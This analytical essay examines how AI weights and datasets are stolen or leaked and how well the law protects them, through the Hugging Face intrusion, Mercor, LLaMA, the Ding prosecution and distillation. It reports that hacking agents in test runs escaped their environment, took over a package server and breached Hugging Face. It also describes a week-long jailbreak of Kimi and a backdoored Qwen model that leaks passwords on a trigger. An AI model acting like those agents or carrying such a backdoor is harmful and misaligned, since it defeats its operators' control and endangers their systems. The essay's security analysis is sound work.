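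Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority. About two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

OpenAI's experience suggests that this may not be enough. On Saturday 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in the company's research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On Sunday 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over the package server, and they shut it down. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but within two days the agents had reached the internet through another flaw. Staff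 responded on a weekend both times, but they underestimated what they had found.

### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses a language model to sort through security data. During the response, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. They matched these logs with Hugging Face's own records and recovered about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into roughly 6,280 groups.

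The agents had encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after they worked out the encryption. If the investigators had stopped there, Hugging Face might have left many stolen passwords in use.

Reading so many records by hand was impractical, so the investigators used language models. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The investigators first tried commercial models on the providers' servers, which noze says included Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

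Forlini (2026) reported that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The company ran the model on its own servers, so no provider could block the work and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company.

Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. It did not want the incident used as an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

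Hugging Face's position is more convincing. A provider cannot unblock everyone who claims to be investigating an attack, because attackers would make the same claim. It can check security teams in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users after the incident. But this helps only organisations that are already approved, and they still have to send their logs to the provider. The incident is a good argument for using open-weight models in investigations, though it does little to settle the wider debate about publishing weights.

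### Mercor: a breach at a supplier

AI developers also give datasets to contractors or buy them from suppliers, whose security they do not control. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The attack affected Mercor and several other companies. Mercor then confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

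The amount of data the attackers took is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have source code and database records, but teiss reported that nobody had independently verified this and that Mercor had not confirmed a link to the group. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reported that a sample of the allegedly stolen data included material from Mercor's internal chat and videos of workers talking to its AI systems.

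At least seven class actions followed within weeks. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative.

*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, because the breach may have revealed how they train their models. A rival could learn what a developer is trying to improve from the instructions that tell workers how to grade answers. Mercor worked for several competing developers, so one breach could expose them all, however well they protected their own servers.

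### Why datasets are harder to protect than weights

Much of RAND's advice for protecting weights depends on keeping few copies and letting few people read them. A dataset, however, may pass through the people who write it, the contractor who collects it, a hosting service and several research teams, each of which may keep a copy. The owner of a popular gated dataset also cannot have a second person carefully review each of thousands of access requests.

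A host could let researchers search a dataset or run calculations on it without downloading it. This would be enough for some studies, but a developer training a model elsewhere needs the actual examples.

Part of a dataset is also more useful to a thief than part of a weight file, which normally won't run. A tenth of a dataset is still usable text, and the thief can choose the best tenth. The agents at Hugging Face did not need to copy data in bulk, because a few small files contained what they were looking for.

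Test answers are easier to protect than training data because test-takers don't need to see them. The owner can keep the answers on a separate server, accept solutions and return only scores. However, developers would then have to send an outsider the output of unreleased models, which for a test like ExploitGym means working attacks on real software.

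## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA and copyright in weights

Researchers can test a model through a server that returns only scores or answers, but they usually need the weights themselves to retrain it or find out which part of it causes an error. Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and companies could apply for a copy. Meta decided on each application separately, and its licence allowed only non-commercial use. It hoped outsiders would work on problems such as bias, toxic language and misinformation, which few of them could study without access to a large model.

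### From approved researchers to everyone

At 16 bits per parameter, the four models together take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents. A torrent lets users download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. One person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's research page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak, according to Fortune (2023).

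Meta tried to limit the spread with takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material that infringes copyright. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. The contractor who wrote the notice had checked a sample of other users' copies of the repository and believed that all or most copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Vice described another notice about a user's copy of LLaMA. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, publicised that notice and warned users not to upload the weights.

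The notices made LLaMA harder to find, but they did not remove the copies that people had already downloaded and were sharing by torrent. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive about the model's "unrestrained availability". They feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the uses of LLaMA they could cite by then were fairly mild. People had used it to automate their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had used it to build a chatbot, Alpaca, which they soon withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers.

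### Why approval did not control the file

Meta could decide who received LLaMA but could not control what they did with it. Each copy was complete, so one leak was enough to expose the whole model. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing it on or losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 0.3% each, it is about 95%. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but the total risk still rises with each approval.

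The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own computers. Either would have worked much like the narrow interface RAND later recommended, and would probably have prevented this leak. It would also have made some research harder, such as the retraining of LLaMA that produced Alpaca. Meta could have run such retraining on its own servers, but its staff would have had to check the researchers' code and whatever they wanted to take away. Putting a different hidden watermark in each copy would have taken less work, but at best it would have shown whose copy had leaked.

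### Does copyright cover the numbers?

In its notice to GitHub, Meta claimed rights in LLaMA as a whole and identified the model only by a link to the announcement. Copyright clearly covers the code that programmers write to run a model. But the weights also work with other code written for the same architecture, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, so Meta needed rights in the weights themselves to stop people from using them.

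The main objection to copyright in weights is that no human wrote them. Suppose a shop sells 20 ice creams when it is 10 degrees outside, 40 at 20 degrees and 60 at 30 degrees. A program that fits a straight line to these figures calculates that sales equal 2 times the temperature. The shopkeeper chose the data and the kind of formula, but the 2 comes from the calculation. A language model's weights are billions of such numbers. Training the model again from another random starting point would produce different weights, but the difference would come from chance, not from anyone's creative choice.

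US copyright law requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office wrote that no court had recognised copyright in material created by non-humans, as JURIST's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) reports. Ham's *Can AI-Generated Works Be Copyrighted?* reports that a federal appeals court has also required human authorship, and that the Supreme Court declined to revisit the rule in 2026. The Copyright Office compares a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, according to Bilzin Sumberg (2026). The user describes the picture, but the machine determines how to produce it. One could say the same of a developer who sets up a training run.

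These statements, like the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, concern the text and images that models produce. Developers have a somewhat better case for authorship than users who write prompts, because they select and mix the data, design the architecture, and often spend months adjusting the training. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices amount to authorship of the weights. Still, a developer who decides that 10% of the data should be computer code doesn't thereby decide the value of any particular weight.

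Supporters of copyright in weights can also point out that copyright protects a compiled program, even though it is a long series of numbers that people can't easily read. The analogy is weak, however, because a compiler translates the program from code that a programmer wrote in a readable language, and nobody writes a readable version of the weights.

Copyright in compilations looks more promising, though it may not extend to the weights. Someone who selects or arranges material creatively can own copyright in the collection, even if a machine made the individual items. A carefully chosen dataset for one specialised task may well qualify, but bulk collection from the web probably doesn't involve enough creative selection. Because the copyright covers the selection of texts, the developer would still have to show that this selection survives in the weights. That argument could backfire,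 because if weights are a compressed form of the training data, the writers of that data may have rights in them too. Courts disagree about this. The Decoder reports that a Munich court treats a work memorised in a model's weights as a reproduction. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the UK High Court rejected a claim that the weights of an image generator were infringing copies (Adde, 2026).

A further obstacle is that weights are functional. EU law denies copyright to expression dictated by technical function, and a weight can only be expressed as its numerical value. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) similarly concludes that US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. No US court appears to have decided the question by late 2026, but the objections seem stronger than the arguments for protection, so section 1201 may not cover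 encrypted weights either.

### The EU database right and a Chinese ruling

The EU also has a database right, which protects investment rather than creativity, so the lack of a human author does not rule it out. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. To qualify, a weights file must be a collection of independent items that are systematically arranged and individually accessible, and the maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting those items.

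It is doubtful whether weights are independent items. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the items must keep their value when separated, and a single weight, such as 0.031, is uninformative on its own. But the court later accepted a topographical map as a database and said that the relevant value is the value to anyone interested in the extracted material. Wolters Kluwer therefore considers the court's test broad enough to include weights.

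The investment requirement is harder to meet. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, the court excluded money spent on creating a database's contents, and training creates the weights. One reply is that training merely structures information already in the dataset, so its cost counts as investment in presentation, but this seems strained because nobody could have looked up the weights before the training run. If courts accepted the argument, the first developer could also control modified versions, since a fine-tuned model would usually still contain a substantial part of the original weights. Only makers based in the EU qualify, so Mistral, a French company, could try to claim the right but Meta, a US company, could not.

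A Chinese court has gone further in protecting a model developer. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, had used drawings by its artists to train a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters. A competitor, Yiruike, then offered a similar effect in its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their layers, and Yiruike did not produce evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under unfair competition law but not under copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

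The court relied on Douyin's investment and the commercial advantage the model gave it. Investment alone does not justify protection under US copyright law, so the ruling is little help to Meta in the United States. The case also concerned a business rival that used the model to attract users. A hobbyist who runs a leaked model on a home computer would be a much less obvious target for an unfair competition claim.

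### What licences can do without copyright

A copyright licence permits something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a third party doesn't need that permission. A licence can still be a contract, but Henderson and Lemley stress that a contract binds only the people who deal with the company.

Suppose Anna accepts Meta's terms, receives the weights and gives them to Ben. Ben posts them online, and Carla downloads them. If Meta can prove what Anna did, it can sue her for breach of contract. It may recover little, because damages normally compensate for a financial loss, and Meta was giving the model away. Ben and Carla never accepted the terms, so Meta can't sue them for breach. If Meta held copyright in the weights, it could sue all three for copying without permission. Trade secret law might help against Ben, but it offers little against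 Carla once the weights are public.

Even the claim against Anna could fail. Some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, because they think federal copyright law overrides the term. A term that stops customers from competing may also conflict with antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses of AI, because private contract terms can also hinder honest research and competition.

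Meta's later licences depend on the same uncertain rights. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its output to improve most other language models. Llama 3.1 dropped this rule but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the names of models derived from it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* forbids spam and fake reviews, among other things. According to ConductAtlas, the Llama 3 licence lets Meta end a user's rights for any breach and demand that they delete the model. A large company that accepted the terms will probably comply, because it has a reputation and assets to lose. But according to Henderson and Lemley, as of 2024 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts.

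### Why takedown notices still work

US law protects a website from liability if it promptly removes material after receiving a takedown notice. The website does not decide who owns the copyright, and it has good reason to comply even when the claim is doubtful. The person who posted the material can object with a counter notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the claimant sues.

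In principle, this forces an owner with a weak claim to go to court or give up, but the objector has to reveal their identity and risk a lawsuit, and few hobbyists want to fight Meta over a free model. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the Heretic project removed its modified Llama models in May 2026 after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. Uncertain rights can thus be effective against people and websites that the owner can identify, but even undisputed copyright would have been of little use against anonymous torrent users.

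Meta was also criticised for relying on copyright in LLaMA while opposing the claims of people whose works it used for training. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* highlighted a Business Insider report on this contrast. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Meta could own a model and still have been allowed to train it on other people's books. But it is awkward to claim copyright in the result of an automatic process while resisting the claims of human authors.

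### Meta's later releases

In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for public download and allowed most commercial uses. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Llama 4 came later. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, objects to calling these models open source because their licences restrict use. A contributor to the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* also complains that Llama 4's licence excludes Europeans from its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

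Meta has since changed course twice. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, according to *Meta Abandoned Open Source. Your Llama Stack Just Changed*. By late September it had released a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download. Willison (2026) welcomed its standard Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the Llama licences. Because that licence permits almost any use, Meta loses little if it turns out to have no copyright in the weights. To protect Muse Spark, Meta relies on keeping the weights on its own servers.

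### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 renewed the argument over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups asked the government not to cut off access, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published their own letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which started with 25 signatories. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 70 companies, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270. Google, Amazon and OpenAI had signed, but Anthropic had not.

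The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying a leading developer for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and depend less on one supplier. The companies admit that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or withdraw. They think the security benefits outweigh this loss of control, because many more people can look for flaws, and defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also point out that closed models can be stolen or fail without outsiders noticing.

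Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and regards models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals or a foreign government that trains a model in secret. He would restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he disagrees with the letter about defence. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

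Others think Amodei exaggerates the risk from open weights. The software developer who writes as antirez considers them the mildest of the major AI risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company during tests of a new model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restrictions may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, computing power or applications and would earn more if models were free, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

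The evidence on safeguards favours Amodei's side. According to CBS News, the security firm Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and the model then gave instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. People also trick closed models this way, but the developers of those models can watch for misuse, close accounts and install better filters. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies on other people's machines. Anyone can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, and a search for such "abliterated" models on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 results.

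Microsoft and NVIDIA, which backed the letter, acknowledged the same limit in guidance for businesses in October. They wrote that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Someone can also add harmful behaviour to a model before passing it on. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model, which then output a project's passwords when its input contained a certain trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a cryptographic signature that shows whether a file matches the one the developer published.

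Both sides have a point about defence, and whether open weights help defenders probably depends on the type of attack. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July intrusion. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, so wide access to capable models may well help defenders there. Amodei's argument is more convincing for biology, where defenders cannot respond nearly as fast. This difference favours testing for specific dangers over general rules about openness. The tests have to come before any release of the weights, even to approved researchers, because LLaMA became public only a week after Meta announced it.

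## The prosecution of Linwei Ding and trade secret law

Because copyright probably doesn't cover weights, a developer that keeps its weights private relies mainly on trade secret law, which does not require a human author. The best-documented AI case under that law is *United States v. Linwei Ding*, in which a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026. Ding took files describing the computer systems on which Google trains and runs its models. They included no weights or training data, but the same statutes would apply to an employee who copied a checkpoint.

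### How the files left Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run machine learning efficiently in its data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the documents he copied covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

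From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding pasted material from these documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google's security software monitored certain transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment does not explain why. Perhaps the software recognised confidential documents by their labels or origin, which would not carry over to a PDF made from a note.

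Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Even at a megabyte per page, they would total 14 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. The theft took a year, and an egress limit of 10 megabits per second would have added only about three hours. A patient employee could copy the most valuable parts of a text dataset by pasting them into a note-taking program, although this would not work for a large weights file.

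Meanwhile, in June 2022, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. In November 2023 he circulated a document to Zhisuan's chat group that said the company had experience with Google's platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

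Google first detected Ding's activity on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December.

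Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched the records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the copying, but apparently nobody searched them for signs of it until 19 months after it began. Google also had an alarm that went off when an employee's badge scans and network addresses made them seem to be in two places at once. The indictment does not mention whether someone else's use of Ding's badge ever triggered it.

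### What the prosecution had to prove

US law has separate offences for stealing a trade secret for commercial gain and for stealing one to benefit a foreign state. Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each offence, with one count of each for every category of documents.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The information | A trade secret | A trade secret |
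| The act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending or possessing it without authorisation | The same |
| Intended benefit | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, or to a body or agent it controls; knowing of this benefit is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
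| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

Neither offence requires the thief to use the secret. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, but copying them with the necessary intent is already a crime. Economic espionage also does not require a foreign government to take part. Ding had asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss those charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft, but Chhabria found no such requirement in the statute, as Courthouse News reported.

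The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In June, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

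The espionage convictions failed because a thief must have the required intent at the time of the theft. The uploads on which the charges rested ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state, such as an application to a government talent programme, came from September to December. Prosecutors pointed out that he had also downloaded the files to his personal laptop in December. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same information again by moving it to another device, and noted that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft.

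On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote in the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison for the thefts, and the defence asked for home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives it as $25,000.

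Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage verdicts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The government normally cannot appeal an acquittal, but it can here because the jury found Ding guilty before the acquittal, so an appeals court could restore that verdict without a second trial.

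### Weights and datasets under the same statutes

Prosecutors would probably find it easier to prove the value of stolen weights than of Ding's documents. His lawyers compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the real value came from the billions Google had invested in infrastructure (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). A defence expert testified that the documents would not allow anyone to replicate Google's technology (Eslinger, *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*, 2026). Neither argument works well for a complete weights file, because a thief can run it.

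An employee's permission to open the weights is not a defence. Unlike computer-misuse law, the trade secret theft statute also covers copying without authorisation. An employee who is allowed to load a checkpoint for an experiment has no authority to copy it to a private drive for a rival.

The required benefit is harder to prove if an employee publishes the weights for free because they believe in open research. Prosecutors could argue that the employee meant to give everyone who downloads the model an economic benefit, but a jury might not accept that. Copying weights for a foreign intelligence service fits section 1831 much better, because the benefit there can be military or political.

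Ding's acquittal also leaves a gap in cases where an insider copies weights and only later looks for a foreign government to buy them. The copying might not count as economic espionage, though handing the file over probably would, since the statute separately covers sending a secret without authorisation.

The federal trade secret theft statute also used to be harder to apply to software that a company used only internally. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading software, because the bank neither sold the software nor planned to. Congress then extended the statute to products and services *used in* commerce. It should therefore cover an unreleased model that helps a company develop its commercial products.

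A dataset can be partly public and partly secret. Suppose a company selects 10 million public web pages and adds 50,000 answers written by experts it has hired. The answers can be secret, and so can the list of selected pages, because the statute expressly protects compilations. If a former employee takes only some of the pages, the company has to show that its selection was valuable and not something others could easily work out. In a related objection, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had to identify which portions of each document were secret. In its response, the Justice Department called this a misunderstanding of the law, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026).

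### What counts as reasonable measures

If an owner has not taken "reasonable measures" to keep information secret, it is not a trade secret, and the defendant wins even if no one disputes the copying. Weak technical protection can therefore expose a file to theft and also defeat the owner's legal claim.

The prosecution listed Google's security measures, including guards, cameras, badge-controlled floors, two-factor authentication, checks on every device that joined the network, and logs of file transfers. Employees received security training and signed an agreement to keep confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit and retain no copies when they left. According to the indictment, only employees whose work related to the trade secrets could access them.

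The defence gave a different account of that last restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Google had also marked a cartoon as confidential, and Ding's lawyers argued that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system.

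These criticisms were serious, since access open to 160,000 people is barely restricted. The jury convicted anyway, but it isn't clear from the verdict which measures it found persuasive. Chhabria let the defence's trade secrets expert, James Pooley, discuss best practices and the trade-offs companies face, but barred him from discussing Google's own practices, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025).

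Other courts have accepted imperfect protection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a federal appeals court explained that precautions have drawbacks, such as slower work, and that an owner need not take every possible one. In a more recent California case, the company Neuron showed investors photographs of its equipment in presentations marked "Confidential & Proprietary", but without confidentiality agreements. The court let the claim go to trial because an implicit expectation of confidentiality can be enough at that stage, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

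But the law does require a minimum level of protection. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder had restricted access to its customer records but encouraged a salesman to keep customer information on his own laptop and phone. The salesman had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company gave him no instructions on securing the data. When he left to start a rival firm, the courts rejected the company's trade secret claim without a trial.

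A developer that lets researchers keep weights on personal laptops would run a similar risk. One that limits read access, logs every read, requires a second person's approval and has confidentiality agreements with staff and cloud providers should be in a strong legal position, even if a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of RAND's SL3 therefore don't mean their weights have no legal protection. Still, a defence lawyer could use RAND's list of controls to ask why a company with a model worth billions hadn't adopted an inexpensive one.

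Datasets are harder to protect as trade secrets because so many people handle them. A gated dataset on Hugging Face with automatic approval would probably fail the reasonable-measures test if its terms did not require users to keep it secret. If a contractor works for several competing developers, each developer needs a confidentiality agreement and some evidence that the contractor keeps its data separate.

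### Lawful copying, publication and foreign defendants

Trade secret law allows a rival to use a training method that it developed independently or worked out by studying a product it bought. The US statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means", its term for wrongful ways of acquiring a secret. Independent discovery matters a great deal for training methods, which several companies may discover within months of each other, but hardly at all for weights, because nobody would arrive at the same trillion numbers by chance.

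The owner also has to prove its case. Comet Technologies, which makes components for chip manufacturing equipment, won $40 million in damages and more than $17 million in legal fees from a competitor, XP Power. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to disprove an essential element of the claim.

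Publication ends secrecy even if a thief is responsible. A California appeals court applied this rule in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), after a program containing the industry's secret method of scrambling DVDs spread across the internet. The court held that the association could not stop one more person from posting the program, because the evidence suggested the information was no longer secret. The same reasoning would probably apply to weights that had spread as widely as LLaMA's.

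A thief abroad may be beyond the reach of US courts. US criminal law covers thefts committed partly in the United States, but prosecutors have to bring the defendant to court, and a foreign court need not enforce an American award of damages. The Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused of stealing DuPont's titanium technology, mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

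The US government has recently tried sanctions instead. A law that took effect in January 2023 requires it to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of US trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* describes the law's first use, in February 2026. On 19 October the government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. The indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital, but MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

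A government can impose sanctions without winning a lawsuit, and they can hurt investors who need American banks or partners. But sanctions can't recover a copied file, and they seem unlikely to affect Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct.

### xAI v. OpenAI and the problem of departing staff

Owners can also bring civil claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without having to meet the criminal standard of proof. Suing a former employee's new employer is harder than suing the employee, because the owner has to show that the new employer itself acquired, used or disclosed the secret, and that it knew or should have known that someone had obtained it improperly.

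xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain source code and information about how xAI builds its data centres. In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the first version of the complaint because it described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI. xAI tried again, and in June a judge dismissed the case with prejudice, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026). xAI therefore cannot file the same claims again, though the ruling does not prevent an appeal.

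Ding's prosecutors had his uploads, his business plans and his false statements to Google. xAI needed comparable evidence about a company whose internal records it could not see. Hiring several people from a competitor is weak evidence of theft, because AI companies constantly recruit from each other. California also does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so researchers can take their general skills with them. A company that sues has to trace particular information to the new employer, which is much easier if the information was in a file than if someone remembered it.

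### Is distillation theft?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and other technical evidence. No court appears to have tested these allegations.

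To win a trade secret claim, Anthropic would first have to identify the secret. The weights are secret, but the answers do not contain them. If an average answer had 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, all 16 million would come to 64 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. The rival gets some of Claude's abilities, and Anthropic sells access to those abilities to anyone who accepts its terms.

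*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a case about a database of insurance prices, offers a possible reply. Anyone could request a single quote on a public website, but the defendants used a program to collect millions. A federal appeals court held that the database as a whole could still be a trade secret, and that using a program to collect more data than anyone could by hand might be improper. Anthropic could argue that asking Claude millions of systematically chosen questions is similar. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes already existed in a database, so copying enough of them reproduced part of it. Claude generates each answer when asked, and the rival still has to train its own model.

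Courts might also disagree about whether the questioning counts as improper means. The statute lists misrepresentation as an example, which seems to cover false identities and accounts opened to get around a ban on users in China. But studying a product's behaviour to build a competing one looks a lot like reverse engineering, and a clause forbidding it in the terms of service may not change that. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering software in breach of its licence was not improper means, although it could still be a breach of contract.

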